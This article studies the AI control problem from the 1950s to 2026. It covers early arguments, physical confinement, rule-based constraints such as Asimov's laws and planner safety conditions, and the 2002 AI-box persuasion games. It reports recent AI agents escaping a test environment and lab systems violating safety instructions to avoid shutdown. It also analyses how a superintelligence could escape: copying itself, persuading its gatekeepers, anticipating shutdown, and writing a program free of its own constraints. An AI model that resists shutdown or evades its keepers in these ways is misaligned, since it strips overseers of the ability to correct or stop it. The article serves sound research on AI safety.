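# Controlling a superintelligence after it escapes human oversight

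## What the question asks and how it was first put, 1951 to 1965

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of how people could keep directing, limiting or stopping a machine much more capable than they are. A *superintelligence* is a system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including science, planning and social skill. No one has built one, but mathematicians and engineers were already asking who would be in charge of such a machine by the early 1950s, when electronic computers were only a few years old. The discussion has spread well beyond specialists since July 2026, when AI agents being tested at the company OpenAI broke out of their test environment. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell asking the builders of these systems, "How do we retain power forever over entities far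 more powerful than ourselves?"

### Escape, loss of control and two kinds of control

*Escape* is the point at which a system acts, or runs copies of itself, where its operators can no longer reliably direct or stop it. *Loss of control* is broader, and has had an official definition since 21 September 2026. The definition appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts brought together by the United Nations. The panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This includes a system that is still running on its owner's computers if the owner cannot make it stop. Escape is one route into loss of control, and probably the worst, since it also ends the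 operators' physical control of the machine.

The word "reliably" matters because stopping a system once does not show that operators could stop it, or a more capable one, the next time. The panel drew that conclusion about the agents of July 2026. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece on military uses of AI, ranks failures by severity, from a wrong recommendation, through an unauthorised action and a failed intervention, to a system that no one can bring back under control. It also argues that people have control only if they can prevent, interrupt or contain the system's actions within the time the task allows. Its example, which requires neither superintelligence nor ill will, is a logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent further down the chain keeps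 issuing changes through a separate service.

Nobody has established how likely a severe loss of control over AI is. The summary page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives neither a probability nor a date for one. In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, John Thickstun, who studies machine learning at Cornell University, says that AI outgrowing human control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He is right about the present, but the argument over superintelligence concerns machines that do not exist yet.

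People can try to control such a machine in two ways. *Capability control* limits what the system is able to do, for example by isolation, weaker hardware or automatic shutdown. *Motivation selection* shapes the outcomes it steers towards, so that it does not use its abilities against people. Researchers still divide along roughly this line. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes one group that works on the objectives of AI systems and another that works on external control and security. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, names three conditions that together could cause people to lose control: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. Motivation selection is meant to remove the first condition, and capability control the other two.

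### Before the machine runs, while people hold it, and after it has gone

Before the machine runs, people can choose its goals, limit its abilities or decide not to build it. But they have to predict its behaviour without having seen it operate.

While the operators hold the machine, they can watch, pause, test and change it, and they still own the electricity supply and the network cables. The difficulty at this stage is recognizing trouble while they can still do something about it. A test is only useful if the machine behaves the same way once the test is over. The operators may also be wrong about which stage they are in.

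Isolation, weak hardware and automatic shutdown all depend on controlling the computers where the machine runs, so they help little after it escapes to other computers. Any goals its designers managed to build into it go with it. Control after an escape is therefore most likely to work through goals that were built in before the machine first ran. If that work was not finished, people's remaining options are to track the machine down and cut off its hardware, bargain with it, or set other machines against it, and in each case they face something that plans better than they do.

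### Why control after an escape is the hardest

Several mechanisms make the position worse, and each rests on an assumption that could turn out to be false.

The oldest worry is that a machine would act too fast for people to intervene. To intervene, someone has to notice a problem, decide what to do, act and check the result, and each round takes at least several seconds. Samuel (1981), a computer pioneer who thought fears of automation largely unjustified, still credited the computer with a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain. If so, one minute of an operator's thought corresponds to nearly two years of the machine's. Samuel gave no measurement for the figure, and fast circuits alone do not guarantee fast thinking. The argument also assumes that the actions that matter happen at computer speed, which is plausible for breaking into a network or moving money. A plan that requires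 a new factory has to wait for it to be built, which gives people time to notice.

A superintelligent program could also be copied, since it is data, and copying data takes almost no effort compared with producing it. Stopping the machine would then mean finding every copy, because any copy left could make more. Suppose that searchers have a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy, independently of the rest. They would find all of 100 copies about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and all of 1,000 copies about once in 23,000 attempts.

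All of this assumes that spare hardware exists, that the copies can reach it, and that its owners do not notice. These conditions would be harder to meet if a superintelligence needed a very large computer. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. A machine that could run only on such installations would have few places to go, most of them in two countries. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be limited in this way or could run on ordinary rented servers, which would give it many more places to go.

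Persuasion matters because locks, switches and permissions work only if the people in charge of them use them, and a system with more social skill than any human might persuade some of those people not to. This assumes that the system can reach them and that human resistance has a limit. Some people may never give in, but a defence that needs every one of several thousand people to hold out fails if one does not, just as a search for every copy of the system fails if it misses one. The evidence from early systems was thin. Rappler's *AI seeking to ‘reduce human control’ among risks tackled in Britain’s AI* reported that a discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit described early signs of manipulative ability in the chatbots of the day and called the findings on AI systems that seek to increase their own control "hotly disputed".

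A capable planner can also anticipate countermeasures. If people would respond to an escape by cutting power to certain buildings, a machine that predicts this can prepare before anyone knows there is an emergency. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats this as an open question about present-day safeguards, which may not work once agents can understand them and plan around them. This assumes that the machine has a goal that human intervention would interfere with. One reason to expect this is that a machine can pursue almost any goal better while it is running. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* also provides some evidence, citing the panel's earlier finding that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The assumption does not hold for every conceivable machine, since one whose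 goals included stopping when asked would have no reason to plan around a shutdown.

Unlike the rest, human dependence can undo control without any action by the machine. If hospitals, power grids and markets run on a system, switching it off hurts the people who give the order. NDTV Profit's *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent* describes how this dependence could develop. A firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, so people hand over control because it is profitable, and find out later that having the authority to intervene does not make them able to. The argument assumes that society gave the system essential work before the escape and kept no way of managing without it. People have more choice over this assumption than over any of the others. The Eurasia Review piece calls for defence programmes to demonstrate, under stress, that their operators can carry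 on without the AI.

The argument that an escape would be unrecoverable depends mostly on a conflict between the machine's goals and people's. Without that conflict, a superintelligence would have no motive to hide copies of itself, win over its guards or prepare for a shutdown. Speed and dependence would still cause trouble even if the machine did not object to being interrupted.

### Turing and Wiener

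The people who first raised the problem, between 1951 and 1965, all pictured a machine its makers could still reach. A method of control would have specified what the makers should do, when, and how to check that it had worked.

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May, Turing (1951) asked where people would stand if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. He thought that even if humans kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He gave the power switch only half a sentence, in a passage mainly about human pride. He did not explain which moments are strategic, how an operator would recognise one, or what would happen if the machine recognised it first. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years.

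In a second talk that year, Turing did not mention switching the machines off. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his forecast that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. Turing referred his audience to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which had imagined something similar. He did not develop the idea further, and some later readers have read both talks as jokes.

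Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave the first worked-out argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when even sound criticism may be useless. A driver who sees a wall may likewise brake too late to avoid it. Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but he rejected the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and that they can therefore intervene at any time.

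Wiener thought control depended on feedback, which requires information as well as force. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, people may have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it. Even a slow machine can cause this problem if it acts faster than people learn about its effects. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

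Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. It kept a record of past games and from time to time changed the weights it gave to pieces, mobility and other factors to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it, and tricks that had once defeated it might no longer work. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is a much weaker sense of escape than the modern one, since anyone could have unplugged the computer. He then considered a learning machine that controls the launch of weapons, where unplugging might come too late. No one could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could choose a strategy that counted as a win but destroyed the country.

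Wiener thought the danger would arrive even without superintelligence, since he expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level of reasoning for a long time. He asked that human understanding keep pace with the performance of the machines, and that where nobody can interfere in time, people be quite sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Both requirements are good, but he did not describe how to meet either, and one of his comparisons suggests that meeting them would get harder as machines became more intelligent. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that the two conflict, and that many clever Greek slaves must have run the affairs of their Roman masters. The comparison is imperfect, because a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, and it is not obvious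 that a machine does.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM attacked that gap in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too. Newspapers had been presenting Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, and they also reported Arthur Samuel's answer.

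Even if Samuel was right on every point of fact, it does not follow that the programmer is in control unless he also knows what his instructions will produce, and often he does not. For example, a few lines of code can check each even number from 4 upwards and halt at the first that is not the sum of two primes. This program has no will and contains nothing that its author did not put there. In 1960 anyone with a little training could have written it and understood every instruction, but no one could have said whether it would ever halt.

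Samuel's own checkers program, which had impressed Wiener, was a better test case. Samuel had supplied the rules, the aim of winning and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but not the weights the program arrived at. Nor could he have supplied the moves that beat him, because he did not foresee them. In his terms, these weights and moves were subsidiary intentions. The danger Wiener described also lies in such intentions, since the factory's unsaleable bottles and the war game's ruinous victory both result from faithfully carrying out what somebody specified.

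Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions. Samuel asked where a machine's aims come from, and on that he had a point against anyone who expects a computer to turn hostile of its own accord. Wiener had once agreed. In 1981 Samuel reviewed an earlier paper of Wiener's, quoted its claim that machines threaten humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and called the conclusion still valid. But the human origin of a shortcoming doesn't make it easier to stop once a fast machine is carrying it out. By 1960 Wiener was asking whether people could step in before the damage was done, and Samuel's reply does not address that question.

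Training has since weakened Samuel's reply, which assumed a programmer who states the intentions in advance. Developers train current AI agents instead of writing in their goals line by line, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. People did choose the training procedure, so a defender of Samuel could answer that everything still came from them, but the principle would then fit any outcome and give an operator no help. Samuel also proposed no method of solving the problem, because he did not think there was one.

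### Good's proviso

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was the first of the four to argue in print about a machine better than people at everything intellectual. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. After building the first such machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good 1964*, from flyingpenguin, reprints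 this passage along with Good's note that he finished the first draft in April 1963.

Good assumed that each improvement would make the next one possible without a steep rise in difficulty. The proviso is the larger problem, because it relies on the machine to supply the method for controlling it, which helps only if the machine is already under enough control to answer honestly. A machine that is cooperative today might help its makers prepare for a stronger one tomorrow, and people have since worked seriously on that idea. The makers would still need some way to tell good advice from bad on a subject the machine understands better than they do. Good also wrote in his introduction that he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use, so advice about controlling the first machine might not apply to its successors.

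Good had come closer to a proposal earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that the outcome, utopia or extermination, would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. This is motivation selection, applied at the right time, before the machine runs. He did not say how to express such an aim in a program or how to check that the machine has it.

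Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who later considered physical confinement in a thought experiment, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. Vinge argued in *Technological Singularity* that people could no more use a machine of the kind Good described as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people as theirs. The comparison is fair about the gap in ability, but it leaves out that rabbits did not design humans or have a say in what humans would want.

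## Physical confinement and built-in rules, 1986 to 1994

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to tell people how to control it, but he described no precautions for the people taking its advice. By the early 1990s, writers on the subject were arguing about two precautions. One was *confinement*, which means running a system in isolation, with few, monitored channels to the outside. The other was to build in rules that the machine could not break, which, unlike confinement, could still work after an escape.

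### Drexler's sealed laboratories and rival machines

Drexler's *Engines Of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom. The isolation he designed in detail was for replicators, microscopic devices that copy themselves. He imagined a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a work space at its centre no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors, a small incendiary charge and a diamond shell surround the work space, so that any attempt to break in burns the contents. A computer in the base passes instructions in and results out. Engineers could safely build even a voracious replicator inside, because the laboratory would let out information but no dangerous devices.

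People would then inspect the results. After a public review of a design's safety, they could make the product outside the laboratory, using machines programmed to make only that product. Drexler valued the pause between design and release as a chance to avoid deadly surprises. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes the same separation of experimental devices from approved products, with a regulatory inspection between the two stages.

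For AI itself, Drexler relied on many differently designed systems to criticize one another. He drew on William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt at MIT, who had suggested modelling AI programs on the scientific community, where some propose ideas and others weed out the bad ones. Within a single system, some parts would make shaky guesses and others would discard most of them, and another part would act as a conscience by rejecting actions on ethical grounds. People would also use separate intelligent machines to check and balance each other, much as constitutions divide power among institutions. He concluded that people could make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards".

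This checking is more effective if the checkers fail independently. Suppose that three systems inspect every proposed design, and that each misses one dangerous design in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous design in a thousand gets past all three. But if they share a flaw that makes them all miss the same one in fifty, the joint failure rate is at least twenty times higher, and a fourth system with the same flaw would not catch those designs either. Very capable systems might also cooperate with each other against the people relying on them. Human institutions often have reasons to expose each other's failings, but it is not clear that rival machines would.

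Isolation is harder to apply to AI than to replicators, as Drexler's own reasoning shows. He thought simple replicators would be easy to contain because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He considered theft of the technology a greater problem because the guards would face intelligent opponents, and he thought no fixed wall would withstand large-scale organized malice. In these respects, a superintelligence with goals of its own is much more like the thieves than the replicators. The sealed laboratory also lets information out while keeping matter in. That works for a replicator, but an AI program consists of information and can affect its keepers through the information it gives them.

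Drexler did not think physical confinement would be enough even for replicators, and his longer-term answer was what he called active shields, a defence made of other machines. He has kept to the broader idea that safety need not depend on trust, and in January 2025 he published a post called "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" in *AI Prospects*.

### The prisoner with slow keepers

Vinge thought that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". In *Technological Singularity* he credited Drexler with the view that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their results. He replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your home, with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that you could find a way to escape over a period of years, measured in your own time.

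A forum post, *satchlj's shortform*, quotes a fuller wording, in which Drexler's confined machine is Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and the prisoner comes up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. This is a better argument than one about picking a lock, because the keepers built the machine to get its advice. If they refuse to act on any of it, they have wasted the great expense of building the machine.

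The ratio of a million is Samuel's figure for the speed of computers relative to brains. Drexler had also used it as a reason for optimism, because machines that fast would have more time for second thoughts. At that ratio, the two clocks compare as follows:

| Time for the keepers | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 5 minutes | 9.5 years |
| An 8-hour shift | about 900 years |
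| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

Vinge's "period of years" therefore lasts only minutes for the keepers. If they inspect the machine once a day, it has about 2,700 years of its own time between inspections. Vinge guessed that a mind of this kind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but by then it would have had tens of thousands of years to work on escaping.

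### What a fast mind still has to wait for

The table assumes that the keepers leave the machine running. They could instead pause it between questions and run it for one second per question, which would give it less than two weeks of thinking time. They would lose much of the benefit of its speed, but that much uninterrupted expert work would still be useful. Vinge's prisoner has no such limit on his time. As with every other control over the hardware, the keepers could no longer ration the machine's time once it escaped.

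The prisoner also has to wait for the world. Suppose that an escape requires a certain amount of thought and a certain number of exchanges with the outside, such as questions that the keepers answer or experiments that they run. The time it takes, by the keepers' clock, is

outside time = (thinking time ÷ 1,000,000) + (number of exchanges × time per exchange).

If a plan takes 100 years of thought and 50 exchanges of one day each, the thinking takes 53 minutes and the exchanges take 50 days. Making the machine another thousand times faster would save less than an hour. The keepers have some influence over the number of exchanges and how long each one takes, since they decide how quickly to answer and can stop answering.

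Even reading would be slow. A page of 2,000 characters contains about 16,000 bits, so it would take 16 seconds to arrive over a line that carries 1,000 bits a second, or about half a year for the prisoner. Thinking for longer cannot fully replace reading. A prisoner can work out a great deal from what he already knows, but he cannot deduce when the guards change shift if nothing he has seen depends on it.

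These limits weaken if the keepers supply a large library at the start, which they probably would, since a machine that knows nothing about the world can't give much advice about it. They also weaken if the machine can run its own experiments, particularly small ones. A test on a few molecules can finish far sooner than a test on a factory, so a confined AI with one of Drexler's sealed laboratories would wait much less. The machine may not need many exchanges. Human prisoners often fail to escape despite having decades to think, but their guards think as fast as they do and can respond to each attempt. Vinge's keepers could not respond in time to a fast attempt, so they would depend on barriers that work without anyone reacting.

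The thought experiment shows that the keepers cannot rely on noticing an escape attempt while it is under way, and that their safety depends on how many exchanges the machine needs to escape, which they do not know. It does not show that a fast mind must escape. People later tried to learn something about the number of exchanges from role-playing games in which one player is the confined machine, and later confinement designs cut the permitted exchanges to almost nothing.

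Vinge thought speed was the lesser part of the problem. He called a human-like mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He admitted that strong superhumanity was hard to describe, but he thought it was the better guide to the future and that many speculations about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

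The distinction matters a great deal for Drexler's plan to examine the results. A weakly superhuman machine thinks thoughts that a person could have had, so a competent person could in principle follow any one of its designs. But a single day's output could represent 2,700 years of work, so its keepers would have to ask for less. If the machine is strongly superhuman, they may not understand even a single page. Rationing its time is also less useful, because it might see in its first few seconds what a fast human would never see. No calculation like the one in the table is possible for such a machine, because nobody knows what it could do with an hour or with ten questions. The prisoner argument is therefore most exact for weakly superhuman machines, which Vinge considered less important.

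### Asimov's laws

Vinge regarded built-in rules as another approach to confinement, with the barrier inside the machine's mind. By far the best-known rules of this kind come from fiction. Isaac Asimov formulated his Laws of Robotics in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and first set them out in the short story "Runaround":

1. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by failing to act.
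2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

In Asimov's robot stories, engineers build the laws into the circuits of the robots' brains, so that a robot should never even consider breaking one. Asimov wrote with relief that the laws were just ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as a long thought experiment about a design and asked whether such rules could reliably control real machines. His two-part article appeared in *Computer*, a magazine for computing professionals, in December 1993 and January 1994.

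Many of the difficulties Clarke found concern the meaning of ordinary words. In one story, someone tells a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism of an experimental spacecraft. "Harm" is even harder to interpret, because people can suffer psychologically as well as physically. One of Asimov's robots can read minds and knows that unwelcome answers hurt, so it tells people what they want to hear. It is following the First Law as it understands it, but its owners can no longer believe anything it says. This would be a serious fault if people hoped to consult a machine about how to control it.

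The laws also depend on how "human" is defined. A designer could define it narrowly, by skin colour, height or accent, and the robot could then hurt anyone the definition left out without breaking the First Law. The meaning can change even without tampering. In another story, robots conclude that they should obey whichever human is most fit by mind, character and knowledge, regardless of bodily form. One of them then recognizes its robot companion as a human more fit than the others, so the laws, though still in place, now require the robots to obey each other.

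Clarke also argued that a robot cannot apply the laws without exercising judgment. Almost any action carries some risk to someone, and a robot that refused every risk would be useless. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor, having judged this the lesser harm. A robot also has to choose between conflicting orders and decide whether to obey a child, a criminal, or an intelligent person who does not understand what he is asking for. Someone might even order it to hurt another person and threaten to kill himself if it refuses. The laws leave these decisions to the robot, and a more capable robot would make more of them.

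The order of the laws matters for a machine that people may want to stop. Clarke noted that the Second Law apparently requires a robot to obey an order not to resist being dismantled. But the First Law takes precedence, and in several stories a robot need not obey an order to destroy itself if obeying would harm a human. A machine that runs hospitals or power grids could apply that exception to nearly any shutdown, and it might be right about the harm. The First Law's clause on inaction also requires the robot to step in wherever it could prevent an injury. People constantly injure themselves and each other, so a superintelligence that took this clause literally would have a reason to take charge of them.

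Asimov later added a "zeroth" law above the original three. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm. *Assimov's three Laws of robotics*, a hobbyist's page, dates the law to 1985. It is weaker than the original three as a means of human control, because a robot applying it has to forecast history and decide what counts as good for the species, and may then overrule any individual who disagrees.

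### A first law that a planner can follow

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, asked what it would take for a real program to obey something like the First Law. They were concerned with software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user on a computer, and they wanted a definition of harm precise enough for the agent to check. They built on existing planning programs, which are given a list of possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the effects it produces, and search for a sequence that leads to the goal. These planners already had to detect when one step would undo something that another step needed. Weld and Etzioni extended that mechanism to detect when a step would do harm.

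The designer states what to protect in one of two ways. A *dont-disturb* condition describes something the agent must not undo at any point in its plan. A *restore* condition describes something the agent may change while it works but should put back afterwards. Dont-disturb conditions take priority over the user's goal, so the agent must give up the goal if it can't reach it without violating one. Restore conditions don't have that priority, so the agent may leave one unmet if it has no other way to reach the goal.

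Suppose a user asks such an agent to free space on a full disk. The simplest plan is to delete the largest files, but a dont-disturb condition covers every file that has no backup, so the planner detects a violation. It can add a step that copies the files to tape first, after which deleting them no longer violates the condition. Weld and Etzioni called this kind of tactic evasion. Another tactic, which they called confrontation, applies when an action does harm only in certain circumstances and the planner can prevent those circumstances. For example, moving a file into a folder may overwrite an older file of the same name, and the agent can avoid this by renaming the older file first. If no tactic works, the agent leaves the disk full. A restore condition might cover compressed files, which the agent could unpack to read but should then compress again.

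The check for harm is also practical, because its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while a cruder method's might grow exponentially with the number of steps. The formal conditions were progress on Asimov's laws, because two people who apply the same conditions to the same plan will agree on whether it is allowed. This gain came partly from attempting less, since a dont-disturb condition restricts the agent's own actions, which covers only the first half of the First Law. Weld and Etzioni asked when an agent should prevent a human from harming herself, but offered only a partial answer.

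The method relies on two things that people could not count on with a superintelligence. The first is a complete model of harm. The planner protects only what somebody has written down, and it predicts damage only from the effects on its list. In the disk example, it may delete a file that is backed up on tape but that a colleague needs in ten minutes, because no condition covers the colleague's need. Programmers can add conditions as such cases come up, as long as the mistakes are small and the agent can do only a few dozen things. But people would want a superintelligence largely because it could find actions that nobody had thought of, and nobody would have listed the effects of those actions.

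It also relies on a planner that cannot change its own constraints. An agent that copies, moves and deletes files may have no action that reaches the part of the program where the conditions are stored, but a system that can write software as well as its makers does. The designers could add a dont-disturb condition that protects the conditions themselves, but the system might write a second program that lacks them, and the designers would then have to define which programs count as its own doing. The system could do this without resenting its constraints, because a planner searches for any sequence of steps that leads to the goal and passes the check, and one such sequence may use an unconstrained program.

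If the conditions survived an escape intact, they would still protect whatever they covered, but nobody could add any that the designers had forgotten.

### Whether safe machines must lose to dangerous ones

Vinge's objection to rules would apply even if they worked perfectly. He argued that a machine bound by rules strict enough to be effective would be clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, he wrote, the economic, military and even artistic advantages of each advance were so compelling that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

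Clarke's examples partly support the first step. A robot that may never put anyone at risk cannot pull a child out of the way of a tractor, and its owner would soon want one that can. If the designers loosen the rule and let the robot weigh risks, it becomes useful again, but its behaviour depends more on its judgment than on the rule. The same reasoning applies to confinement, since a machine connected to the outside world can do more for its owner than one that only answers questions through a narrow channel.

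Vinge's argument fails if the rules barely hinder the work that people want done. He compared machines' abilities in general, but most buyers care about particular tasks. A surgical robot that is incapable of murder can do less overall, but it is no less useful to a hospital. His argument is stronger for war, where doing harm is often the purpose, and for any work where the quickest method puts someone else at risk.

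It also fails if buyers refuse dangerous machines. Weld and Etzioni predicted this, warning that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone had a credible means of making them safe. On that view, good rules help sell a product. Weld and Etzioni were probably right about products whose faults show up early and hurt the customer, such as an agent that deletes its owner's files. But a superintelligence might give excellent service until the day it escaped, and the damage would fall on people who had never bought it. Customers could not learn from that kind of fault in time, and until then competition would keep favoring whatever worked best.

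It can fail in a third way, if the most careful developer is far enough ahead. Drexler accepted that rivalry would drive the technology forward, and he wanted the democracies to keep a lead comfortable enough to let them proceed with caution, because people who feared losing the race might panic. How long such a lead lasts depends heavily on how much the rules slow the machine. Suppose a cautious developer starts a year before its rival and both machines then work at steady rates. If the rules leave the cautious machine 90 per cent as productive as the other, the rival catches up nine years after it starts. If they halve its output, the rival needs one year, and if they cut it to a tenth, about six weeks. (The time to catch up is the lead multiplied by r/(1 − r), where r is the share of productivity that remains.) These times are the same if both machines improve exponentially and the rules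 slow the rate of improvement by the same proportion. Because the lead is temporary, the developer would have to use it to find rules that slow its machine less or to prepare a defence against the rival's machine.

The remaining possibility is for governments to agree to hold every developer to the same rules, so that nobody gains by dropping them. Drexler doubted that they could verify such an agreement, because AI software is intangible. He asked how anyone could be sure that some hacker in a basement was not close to a strategic breakthrough. His objection would be much weaker if a superintelligence needed one of the largest computers in the world, because inspectors can find a building large enough to house one.

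## The AI-box role-playing games of 2002

Vinge's prisoner gets out with the help of the people who listen to his advice. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tested whether such people could refuse to release the prisoner, whatever he said. Yudkowsky played the prisoner, and his opponent played the *gatekeeper*, the person who talks to a confined system and has the power to release it.

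### The claim and the rules

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to the Extropians mailing list dated 6 July, presented the dispute over confining an AI as a dialogue. One speaker proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other answers that an AI more intelligent than any human would talk them into releasing it. The first speaker cannot imagine anything the AI could say to change his mind, because "I can always just say no."

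The claim that no argument could persuade a person to release an AI is strong, since it covers everything a more capable mind might say. In his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky argued that people who cannot think of a convincing argument have learned only that their own search has not found one. A single release refutes the claim for the person who made it, so even one game can be informative.

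The two players talk over a private text channel. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand to believe anything, but has to stay for at least two hours. The AI player can continue after that for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's report, summarises the other main rules: the AI player may not offer real bribes or threaten physical harm, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. Neither player reveals what they said to each other.

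The rules favour the gatekeeper, who does not have to argue at all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's version lets the gatekeeper type "k" after every message and browse other websites in the meantime. When Michael Wiik objected on the mailing list that the AI player could cheat, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper sends an email saying "I let the AI out". Cheating would therefore achieve nothing without the gatekeeper's consent.

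### The games and their results

The first gatekeeper was Nathan Russell, in March 2002. Yudkowsky promised him $10 if he kept the AI in the box for the whole game, but Russell let it out.

David McFadzean, who played in July, knew about that result and did not think it proved anything. He told Yudkowsky that he could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to get him to release it, and they bet $20. McFadzean also let the AI out, but only after the two hours had passed, when he could have stopped listening and won. Yudkowsky told the list that the game lasted about four hours in total.

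People then began to offer Yudkowsky much larger stakes, including $5,000 if he could talk his way out. He played three more games, after checking that his opponents could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the other two, bringing his total to three releases in five games. He then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

Justin Corwin played many more games than Yudkowsky. Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that he played 26 with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. They report that both men secured their release in many games, but not all, and do not say in how many Corwin succeeded. A commenter on Tuxedage's report recalled one person's series in which every gatekeeper but one gave in. This may have been Corwin's series, but the commenter called the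 memory "extremely fallible", so it cannot establish his number of releases.

Later players had mixed results. In 2013 Tuxedage won one game as gatekeeper and another as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic. The titles of Tuxedage's other posts from that year mention three losses. Another player's report, *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, describes a loss to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Tuxedage had once said that winning as the AI was much easier than most people assume, but after doing it wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and called the exceptions statistical anomalies.

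### Objections and replies

The secrecy drew complaints at once. When a list member called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused, saying that readers would just decide that they would not have been convinced. He had a point, because a person who can resist one argument might still give in to a different one. But secrecy also prevents anyone else from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have responded to something that would also move a real guard, or to something that matters only in a game. Yudkowsky later said that he had used no special trick and had not bribed anyone. In the game between Tuxedage and SoundLogic, someone else read the logs and confirmed that both players had followed the rules, which makes cheating less likely but does not explain why the gatekeeper released the AI.

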